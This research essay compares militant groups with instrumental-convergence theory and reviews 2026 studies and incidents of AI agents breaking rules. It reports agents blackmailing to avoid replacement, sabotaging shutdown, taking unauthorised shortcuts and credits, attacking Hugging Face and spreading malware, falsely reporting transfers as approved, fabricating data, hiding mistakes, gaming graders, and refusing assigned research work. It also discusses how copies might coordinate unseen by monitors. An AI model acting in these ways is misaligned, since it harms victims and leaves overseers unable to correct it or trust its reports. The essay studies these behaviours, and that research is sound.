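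Predicting someone who holds a sacred value requires knowing which trades that person refuses. The strength of the commitment matters less, since people who strongly opposed a compromise but did not hold the issue sacred still responded to benefits. Surveys can identify refusals among the public, but leaders negotiate, so *Reframing Sacred Values* reports interviews with leaders on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and compares their answers with those of their constituents.

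To predict someone with false beliefs, an observer has to work out the odds as that person sees them. Sermons, internal letters and training manuals may be better guides than the true odds. Reader mentions a project funded by the American government in which researchers analysed Asahara's sermons for signs that could reveal violent intentions in other leaders. To be useful, such signs would have to predict violence by groups the researchers had not studied, because it is easy to find warnings in a leader's words once everyone knows what he did.

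## Whether extremist groups show the drives predicted for AI

An observer has to study a militant leader closely to estimate the odds as that leader sees them. Instrumental convergence would make much of this study unnecessary. If almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive, gather resources, keep its goals and improve its abilities, groups as different as ETA and Aum Shinrikyo should both pursue these aims. Bostrom and Omohundro were writing about machines, but their argument doesn't depend on the agent being one.

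The theory holds that groups seek survival and money as means to their goals, so a group should give up either one when it stops serving the group's goal.

### Survival

A suicide attacker gives up their life, which the theory predicts nearly every agent will protect, but the group that sends the attacker usually tries to survive. Similarly, Bostrom noted that software might not care about any one copy of itself if other copies could continue its work.

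In 1992 the political scientist David Rapoport estimated that perhaps 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year, and dozens of later works repeated the figure. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year*, checked the estimate against eight global datasets. The share of groups that did not survive their first year ranged from 25% to 74% and averaged 52%. Groups tend to last longer in the smaller datasets, probably because those datasets miss small groups that soon disappeared. The larger datasets may count one group's aliases as several short-lived groups. In four datasets, between 35% and 78% of the groups that survived their first year ended before their tenth.

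Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), which covers 457 groups, puts the average lifespan at about eight years. That average is consistent with a high failure rate in the first year. If half of all groups lasted one year and the other half lasted 15, the average would be eight.

The way a group ended is better evidence of how hard it tried to survive than its lifespan is, because a determined group can still lose to the police. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) covers 648 groups that were active between 1968 and 2006. This table combines that study's percentages with the totals in ASIS International's *The End of Terror* (2013), so the last four counts are approximate.

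| Status by 2006 | Groups | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | 244 | 38% |
| Splintered, with members still using terrorism | 136 | 21% |
| Turned to nonviolent politics | 115 | 18% |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 107 | 17% |
| Achieved their goals | 27 | 4% |
| Military force defeated them | 19 | 3% |

Jones and Libicki count a group as having ended when it stops using terrorism, even if the organisation survives. The FMLN, a left-wing movement in El Salvador, disarmed after a peace agreement in 1992 and became a political party. RENAMO in Mozambique did much the same and won 112 seats in parliament in 1994. An organisation can therefore survive by giving up violence.

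The 27 groups that stopped after achieving their goals fit the theory well, because a group no longer needs to survive once it has what it wanted. Some had little to do with the result. Several Armenian groups, for example, disbanded when the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. When militants in Afghanistan learned in 1988 that the Soviet army planned to leave, however, they decided to stay together while they looked for a new cause.

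Cronin thinks many groups put their own survival first. In Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues (2011), *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends*, Abrahms quotes her view that "organizational survival overshadows the [stated] cause" and that groups usually negotiate because something threatens the organisation. Abrahms takes this as support for the view that members mainly want one another's company. Cronin replies that this model and the strategic model are both too narrow, partly because they neglect the audience for the violence.

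If a group values survival above its cause, survival has become a final goal, which instrumental convergence doesn't predict. But studying long-lived groups may make groups in general seem to care more about survival than they do. Suppose 50 groups are careful and have a 90% chance of surviving each year, while 50 others are reckless and have a 60% chance. After five years, about 30 careful groups and four reckless ones remain. A researcher who studied only the survivors would conclude that nearly all groups are careful, when only half of the original 100 were.

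The record therefore supports the prediction that organisations try to survive, even when this harms their members. It is less clear that they do this to achieve their stated goals.

### Resources

Almost every group needs money, and many need it more urgently than better weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 assessment by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Groups have mostly borrowed their fundraising methods from organised crime. CSIS expects AI to help them raise money mainly by making fraud, such as fake charities and forged documents, more convincing.

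Resources also seem to be useful in the way the theory predicts. Jones and Libicki found that the largest groups lasted longer than the smallest and achieved their goals more often. Some groups may be large partly because they lasted, since a group that lasts has more time to grow.

Even so, most groups stay small. Nearly two-thirds of those in the study had fewer than 100 members. Many probably wanted to grow and couldn't, but growth also attracts stronger opponents. Military force caused 7% of the endings that Jones and Libicki analysed, but 25% among groups strong enough to fight an insurgency. A group that holds territory can tax people and train recruits there, but an army then knows where to find it. In 2000 Britain sent about 4,500 soldiers and an aircraft carrier to Sierra Leone, where they helped defeat the rebel Revolutionary United Front. Cases like this fall under Bostrom's exception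 for resources that powerful rivals already hold.

Groups for which money replaced the cause are harder to reconcile with the theory. Abrahms writes that the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla movement in Colombia, came to emphasise "cocaine over communism". An agent that wanted money only for the revolution should have kept spending it on the revolution. One possible explanation is that a profitable group attracts recruits who want the profits and who eventually run the group.

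Abu Sayyaf in the Philippines is a less certain example because Cronin found little concrete evidence that it had an ideological mission to lose. John Schindler, another contributor to the roundtable, adds that one of its founders was reportedly working for Philippine military intelligence.

The record of extremist groups supports the prediction that agents generally need resources, but not that they accumulate them without limit. Cases like the FARC also count against the assumption that resources remain a means to a group's original goals.

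### Stable goals

Bostrom expected agents to resist changes to their final goals, and violent groups do try to. They screen recruits, and Berman and Laitin argue that some demand sacrifices that drive away people with weak commitment. These efforts often fail. West Germany's Red Army Faction moved from seeking revolution at home to championing the Palestinian cause. Left-wing groups of the 1970s were generally bad at passing on a clear aim after their first leaders died or went to prison. In all four datasets in which Phillips could compare ideologies, left-wing groups were more likely than religious or ethnic ones to end within a year.

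Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2020), in *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016*, analysed 760 groups and found that religious ones had been more resilient than others since 2001. But none of the religious groups that ended during the period Jones and Libicki studied had achieved victory. A goal that is almost impossible to achieve may help a group last, because the group always has more to do.

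Individual members can change their minds faster than their organisations do. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German militant who helped take oil ministers hostage in Vienna in 1975, left because he was tired of living in hiding and had come to find his comrades' beliefs callous. In the 1980s Italy offered militants shorter sentences if they renounced violence and gave information about their groups, and 389 people had accepted by 1989. Some of them may have kept their political goals and wanted less time in prison.

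Splits and turns to politics are weaker evidence of changed goals than they first appear. If half a group accepts a peace deal and the other half leaves to keep fighting, those who leave may be protecting the original goal. A group that forms a political party may also still have the same goal. Colombia's M-19, for example, gained a role in discussions about a new constitution when it gave up its weapons, which was arguably a better way to change the country than fighting.

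Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow aims, such as changing one policy, were more likely to turn to politics than groups that wanted an empire or a social revolution. This is partly because governments can offer a compromise on a narrow demand. Their other explanation is confusing because they argue in one passage that narrow goals make groups more willing to try nonviolence, and in another that broad goals do.

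The prediction that goals will stay stable is the least accurate of the predictions. Extremist groups try to keep their goals stable, as the theory predicts, but their goals often change within a few years.

### Better weapons and technology

Most extremist groups don't constantly look for more powerful weapons, even though an agent with an extreme goal might be expected to. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Familiar weapons work well enough, and a new one that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Few members are scientists, and experiments give the authorities more chances to detect the group.

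The risk of discovery grows quickly with the number of experiments. If each test of a new weapon carries a 10% chance of discovery, a group that needs ten tests has only a 35% chance of finishing them undetected. Unless the new weapon is much better than its existing ones, the group should leave the testing to others.

Extremist groups tend to adopt technology once armies or companies have shown that it works, or when anyone can buy it. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bombs with a cheap Swiss timer sold to remind motorists when their parking would expire. The September 11 attackers combined two familiar methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. In 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab.

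So far, groups have used AI in the same opportunistic way. Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region that includes Afghanistan, made AI-generated news bulletins after an attack on a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024. Indian investigators reportedly allege that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. CSIS expects AI to make inexperienced attackers modestly more competent, but not to replace the money, trust and practical experience that complicated attacks require. It also warns that even a small chance of a biological catastrophe deserves attention, especially when the potential attackers want mass death and have no supporters to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientists and spent years on failed experiments, is the best-known exception to extremist groups' general caution.

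This qualifies the prediction without contradicting it, because Bostrom expected agents to develop technology only when it was worthwhile. It also suggests that caution depends on how dangerous it is to experiment. An AI system that could test its methods in a private simulation, with a 0.1% chance of discovery each time, would have a 99% chance of completing ten tests unnoticed. Such a system could innovate much more than a cautious terrorist group with the same kind of goal.

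### Leaders and recruits

These comparisons all treat a group as one agent, but its members often want different things. Jacob Shapiro's *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) explains why leaders struggle to control their subordinates. Leaders need reports, accounts and messages to check how members use money and violence. The same records help the police find the group, so leaders have to balance control against secrecy.

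For example, suppose an unsupervised cell has a 40% chance of attacking the wrong target, which would lose the leader 10 units of support. The expected loss is 4. Regular reports cut the chance of a wrong target to 10%, but they also create a 5% chance that the police will destroy the group, which the leader counts as a loss of 50. The expected loss is now 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the leader asks for reports. If better surveillance doubles the chance of discovery, the expected loss with reports rises to 1 + 5 = 6, and the leader stops asking for them. The cell then attacks the wrong target more often, although nobody's goals have changed. An observer who saw only the attacks might conclude that the group had become more extreme.

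Abrahms and Potter (2015), in *Explaining Terrorism*, tested the related idea that groups with weak leadership are more likely to attack civilians. In a sample from the Middle East and North Africa, groups without centralised leadership were especially prone to attacking them. In the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region, violence became much less selective after drone strikes weakened groups' leaders. *Leadership matters*, published later in 2015, reports the same shift from military to civilian targets after successful Israeli strikes on Palestinian leaders.

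Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, suggests three reasons. Junior members may hope that an atrocity will earn them promotion. They have fewer resources, so they choose easier targets. They also have less experience, and may not realise that killing civilians usually makes governments less willing to compromise. The first reason works only if somebody in the group rewards atrocities, and leaders who oppose atrocities presumably would not.

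The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades are one of Abrahms and Potter's main cases. Abrahms had earlier cited the group's attacks after Israel's offer of January 2001 as hard for the strategic model to explain. Abrahms and Potter argue that the group turned to terrorism because pressure on its leaders freed junior members to act on incentives they already had. If so, the attacks reveal little about what the leaders wanted.

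Governments often attack leaders when violence is already rising, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* describes how the researcher Rigterink dealt with this by comparing strikes that hit their target with those that missed, since whether a missile hits depends partly on luck. Of about 379 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, 137 targeted an individual leader.

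The effect of losing a leader also depends on what the leader wanted. In Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), Abrahms argues that leaders often restrain their followers, but Islamic State was an exception because it was "maximally extreme". Losing a leader can also weaken a group while making it more brutal. Hou and colleagues found that a leader's death increased the odds that a group would fail.

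Rational choice can still explain much of this, but analysts have to apply it to leaders and recruits separately. A recruit who wants promotion and a leader who wants foreign sympathy may each choose sensibly, yet together produce a campaign that helps neither the cause nor the organisation.

### Are human groups a fair test?

A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that terrorist groups are too weak to test a theory about superintelligent machines, because stronger opponents stop them from gathering resources or developing weapons. Tarsney's analysis also implies that the theory should be most accurate for an agent far more capable than everyone around it, which no terrorist group has ever been.

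This is a good reply to the evidence on size and weapons, but it doesn't explain the changes in goals as well. If weakness were the only problem, the richest groups should have been the best at keeping their original aims, yet the FARC's wealth seems to have helped displace its cause. The reply also limits how far the theory applies to AI systems that are not yet powerful enough to ignore their opponents. Like terrorist groups, such systems might keep to methods that work and avoid attention.

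The defender could also say that extremist groups are too divided to fully show the predicted drives. A single AI system has no ambitious recruits, and copies of one model may agree far more than members of a human group do. Copies would then have less need to supervise one another, and money would be less likely to attract members with other aims. On this view, the comparison suggests that a unified AI system would follow Bostrom's predictions more closely than any human group has.

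Researchers don't yet know how unified AI systems will be. Developers already run agents in teams, and copies of a model that receive different instructions may pursue different goals. If such copies tried to work together against their developers, they might also have to choose between control and secrecy, because any messages they used to coordinate could alert the people monitoring them. But they would avoid much of Shapiro's dilemma if their shared training led them to make the same choices without communicating. Researchers could measure this by giving copies that can't communicate the same opportunity to break a rule and checking how often they act alike.

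## How AI agents behave when a goal conflicts with a rule

Researchers can put an AI agent in the same situation many times, change one feature, and count how often it breaks a rule, which would be impossible with militants. If agents break rules to serve their goals, they should do so more often when it helps and less often when a permitted method works just as well.

### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

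In one of the best-known studies, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed 16 models in simulated companies and threatened some of them with replacement. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the models sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information. Blackmailing someone to avoid replacement looks like the self-preservation that Bostrom predicted, but a model might also do it because it suspects a test or is continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that changing how strongly the models in Lynch's study believed they were being tested also changed their behaviour.

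A second dispute concerns shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple maths problems, and some models often sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same setting and concluded that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. A model that resists shutdown because it thinks its user wants the problems finished should stop resisting once the instructions are clear, whereas one that values its own survival should continue. On this evidence, the high sabotage rates are a poor measure of self-preservation.

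Agents misbehave less in less dramatic tests. Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for self-preservation, resource acquisition and similar behaviour in realistic settings and found low rates, though these were very sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently.

### When the permitted route is blocked

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. They gave agents seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt didn't mention. In one task, an agent must keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can scale the service back and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include using someone else's account and disabling a shutdown control.

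Ten models each ran three times on each of eight versions of every task, for a total of 1,680 runs. The software recorded whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the count doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its reasons. Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. This table converts the reported differences between versions into counts.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
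|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| As standard, but with monitoring | 6 |
| As standard, but with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| As standard, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Of the 86 cases, 18 came from versions that permitted the shortcut and 14 from the version with a vague policy, so not all of them broke a rule. In the five versions that clearly forbade the shortcut, agents used it in 54 of 1,050 runs, also 5.1%.

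Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and judged that in 83 of them the agent had used the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official procedure first. This resembles substitution by militants. In the two versions that permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is further evidence that usefulness matters.

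A rational choice model can explain why raising the stakes had no effect, because the official route was open in those versions. Suppose both routes are certain to work, finishing the task is worth $w$, and breaking a rule lowers the expected value by 15. The official route is worth $w$ and the shortcut is worth $w - 15$, so the agent should follow the rule however large $w$ is. If the official route is blocked, the agent has to choose between the shortcut, worth $w - 15$, and doing nothing, worth 0. It should then follow the rule when $w$ is 10 and break it when $w$ is 100. The benchmark didn't combine high stakes with a blocked route, so it didn't test the case in which a rational choice model predicts that stakes matter most.

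The differences between models were as striking as those between versions. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. To predict a model's behavior, an observer would need to know how much weight it gives the rule, as well as the goal and the obstacle. Even with the official route blocked, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs.

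Some agents also misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, since a model can misreport its work by mistake.

In a small follow-up with the official route blocked, the two Gemini models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agents of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. If an agent wanted to complete the task no matter what, a way to report failure shouldn't have helped much.

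These results suggest that some agents break rules as a means of completing the task they were given. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different final goals, and this benchmark didn't vary final goals in that way. The results also didn't show agents making long-term plans against their users.

### How rates change during training

If agents learn to seek power because it helps them achieve goals, training that rewards success should make them seek it more. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers have released copies from many stages of training. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that software could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems.

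Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies, called checkpoints, the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
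| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The final rate is well below the starting rate, and the difference is statistically significant. A larger model in the same family also started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%. This is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always make a model more inclined towards such behaviour.

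The early rise is less certain. Most of it happened before reinforcement learning began, when the model was learning from preferences. The rate was 34.2% shortly before step 200 and 38.2% at the next checkpoint, so the peak may be partly noise. Judgments from two judge models matched on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model.

The prompts also tested what the model wrote, whereas the agents in the office tasks had real files and tools to use. A model could learn to write less about evading shutdown without becoming less likely to evade it. Rewarding correct answers to short maths problems may also give a model little reason to seek resources, but training on long projects might give it more.

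### Steady goals or scattered errors?

So far, these studies measure how often agents misbehave. To predict an agent's behaviour from its goal, an observer also needs to know whether its failures have a consistent direction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of misaligned AI assume a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", although humans often behave inconsistently and pursue objectives that change over time. On this "hot mess" theory, advanced AI might also fail through inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives.

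Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the theory into something measurable. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance:

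$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, a variance of 16 and an incoherence of 1. A third model answers 10, 14, 14 and 18. Its average answer is 14, so its squared bias is 16. Its variance is 8, so its incoherence is one third. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation that works with probabilities.

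Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time. A system with a settled desire to survive should be more consistent, at least if it answers honestly.

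The results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models became larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

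Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They found that averaging several attempts reduces variance. For example, if a model's squared bias is 2 and its variance is 8, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 2 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But an agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts because it can't undo its first.

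### Objections to the hot mess result

RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. It is variance's share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes better at everything. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a stronger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9. Incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the stronger model makes a tenth as much error and is closer to the target on average. A very capable system could therefore have high incoherence by this measure and still pursue a harmful goal competently.

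RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger, and that small models in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal.

A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the result about length. A long chain of reasoning may support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the question, and we could learn little about the models from the result.

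Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted that some of the accompanying publicity was careless but defended the measure. He argued that if most of a model's remaining error is variance, copies of the model that pursue goals nobody trained them to pursue are less likely to share the same goal. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

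The result on length seems stronger than the result on size, but neither measures goals directly. A militant group that chose its targets at random to confuse the police would look inconsistent to anyone who recorded only its targets. To measure how consistent an agent's goal is, researchers would have to check whether its varied actions lead to the same end.

Hägele and colleagues also exclude an important kind of error, the kind that arises when training rewards the wrong thing. They believe their tasks rewarded what the researchers wanted, but they worry that bias would dominate if training did not. A capable model might then learn to pursue the wrong target consistently, and one likely target is the approval of whatever scores its work.

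### When the goal is the grader's approval

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model whose goal is to help users will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score. A reward-seeking model pursues a high score even against the wishes of users or developers, so an observer can detect reward-seeking only where those wishes conflict with what the grader rewards.

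Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such conflicts by changing what models believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy follows the style it believes the grader prefers, the grader's wishes must be influencing it more than the other authority's. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a model might recognise the test.

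They applied this method to four checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3. These had learned to solve problems but had received no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed comparatively little.

Another test involved honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. This table shows how often it broke the promise.

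| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much more honest when it believed the grader valued honesty. An observer who saw only those runs could easily have concluded that the checkpoint itself valued honesty.

In this experiment, Højmark and colleagues changed one of the model's beliefs and predicted which behaviour would change if the model had the goal they suspected. Terrorism researchers have rarely been able to test for a goal this way instead of inferring it from past behaviour.

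This evidence still doesn't establish why a model pleases the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that approval could be the model's final goal or a means to another, such as avoiding changes to its values. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the view that o3 simply sought reward at this stage of training and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

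A model's reason for seeking a high score or approval affects how likely it is to seek power. A model whose only goal was a high score on its present task would have little reason to survive once it had the score, and much of Omohundro's argument wouldn't apply to it. It might still interfere with the grader if it could. A model that sought approval to protect another goal might behave well until graders no longer had any power over it.

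The trend in o3 may not hold for other models. vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* trying the same method on Olmo 3, the model family that Alparslan and colleagues studied, and finding no such effect. Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter, such as length or variety of tasks.

In theory, more varied training could favor reward-seeking. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind earns reward in 1% of training, whereas a habit of working out what the grader wants could earn reward in all of it. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a toy model, where more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait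 more common. Such measurements could help test explanations like this one, because most of the debate so far has relied on qualitative arguments.

Training a model to cheat may also make it more sensitive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. When the models chose between two coding styles, switching the grader's preference changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

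### What agents did outside experiments

In 2026, AI agents broke rules in ways that affected real people and companies. Lemieux and Abouzeid analysed 18 incidents, mostly from training and evaluation, using reports from developers, governments, victims and independent investigators. They call the agents deviant rather than criminal because criminal law requires intent.

The largest incident happened in July, during an evaluation at OpenAI. Agents turned an internal software store into a message board, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human directing the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days.

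Nobody disputes that the agents did this, but investigators disagree about why:

- Hugging Face's investigators think the agents believed that it held the solutions to their test, and tried to cheat.
- METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scorer.
- OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the right answer. They wrote that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method, but it made no such check.

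If OpenAI is right, much of the attack did nothing to help the agents score well. To predict it, an observer would have needed to know what the agents believed about the grader, not just how the grader worked. The same is true of militants who act on false beliefs. Some agents read the same messages and refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Some agents had faulty instructions that left no permitted solution, but others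 with correct instructions did similar things, so the lack of a permitted solution can't fully explain the behavior.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. In the worst case, a model released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on how the exercises were set up. In September it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation, a belief that would have excused carrying on. Another model stopped when it recognised a real company.

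Other, smaller incidents were just as relevant to the question of goals. The research organisation Transluce found agents that began with an ordinary search for data and, when that failed, probed public websites for weaknesses. An OpenAI model that couldn't find county earnings figures invented nine and presented them as copied from a chart. During training, some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol left themselves notes with instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher reward.

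An agent can also refuse a task for what look like moral reasons. In an experiment at Anthropic, a Claude agent declined to invent new kinds of misbehaviour and explained its discomfort in a shared notebook. Later agents read the notebook and declined too. Staff took three days to notice, because the usual measurements of progress looked normal.

### Which theories of crime fit

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared the incidents with 11 groups of theories about human wrongdoing. Theories about opportunity fit best, partly because they don't need to explain motive. According to routine activity theory, a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. In the Hugging Face case, nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but failed to alert the staff on duty.

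Theories about organisations also fit these events. OpenAI staff noticed problems in late May, but their warnings didn't lead to an adequate response. All three organisations ran their tests without some of the safeguards that they or the developers used in products. An observer could therefore have expected trouble without knowing the agents' goals.

Strain theory only partly fits how these agents behave. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people find their own methods when a society stresses a goal but blocks the legitimate means to it. About 93% of the discussion on the OpenAI message board concerned 198 test problems that no model had solved, but Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that a proper test of the theory would compare blocked tasks with feasible ones under identical safeguards. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a similar comparison in their office tasks, where blocking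 the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. This result supports Merton's claim about blocked means, though it doesn't show that agents feel anything like human frustration.

Rational choice theory also fits in part. Agents compared options, changed tactics and looked for easier methods. After OpenAI rebuilt its software store and erased the message board, agents set up a new board within four days. But Lemieux and Abouzeid found no sign in the incidents that offenders lost anything by offending, since the damage fell on developers and victims. They found evidence for the payoff formula's $q$, the chance of success, but not for its $c$, the offender's loss if caught.

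Theories of crime that depend on emotion or impulsiveness fit these agents worst. One version of strain theory attributes crime to anger and other negative feelings, but nobody has established that these agents have such feelings. Self-control theory predicts that offenders will be impulsive and short-sighted, but the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents kept working for 10 to 34 hours.

### Why motives remain uncertain

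Lemieux and Abouzeid give separate confidence ratings for who acted and why. They are highly confident that AI agents carried out most of the incidents, but highly confident about the cause in only one case, a set of academic experiments in which pricing agents learned to keep prices high.

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not describe what produced the behaviour, and it can be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic's investigators first took the model's account of being in a simulation as a reason to blame the set-up, and later as a sign of bias. Different explanations can also fit the same incident. The invented earnings figures might come from a strong desire to complete the task, a habit that training happened to reward, or an attempt to satisfy a grader.

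The incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because they include only cases that someone noticed and disclosed. OpenAI's monitoring covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reports. Only the UK institute said how many runs it conducted in total, and it had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

Even if written reasoning doesn't reveal an agent's motive, it might help predict its behaviour. Criminologists have long suspected that people excuse an offence to themselves before they commit it, but they usually hear the excuse only afterwards. AI agents often write their excuses down before they act. On the OpenAI message board, some agents that recognised the attack was forbidden joined anyway, while others declined. Researchers could compare what the two groups wrote beforehand, then check whether the same differences predict which agents break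 rules in new tests.

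## Whether AI agents can be deterred or bargained with

When AI agents broke rules in 2026, they looked for methods that worked, but the reports contained no evidence that the agents lost anything by breaking the rules. Deterrence by punishment depends on a loss like the years in prison that a bank robber risks, and it is much less clear what a language model risks.

### What an AI agent could lose

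In the payoff formula for a forbidden act, $wq - pc$, raising the chance of capture $p$ makes no difference if the cost of capture $c$ is zero. Whether a penalty is a cost at all depends on what the agent wants:

| Penalty | An agent that would avoid it | An agent that wouldn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down this copy | Only this copy can finish its task | Other copies will finish the task |
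| Retraining | Wants future versions to share its goal | Cares only about its present task |
| A lower score in training | Seeks reward | Seeks something the grader doesn't control |
| A fine for its owner | Works for its owner's profit | Has a goal that doesn't depend on its owner's money |

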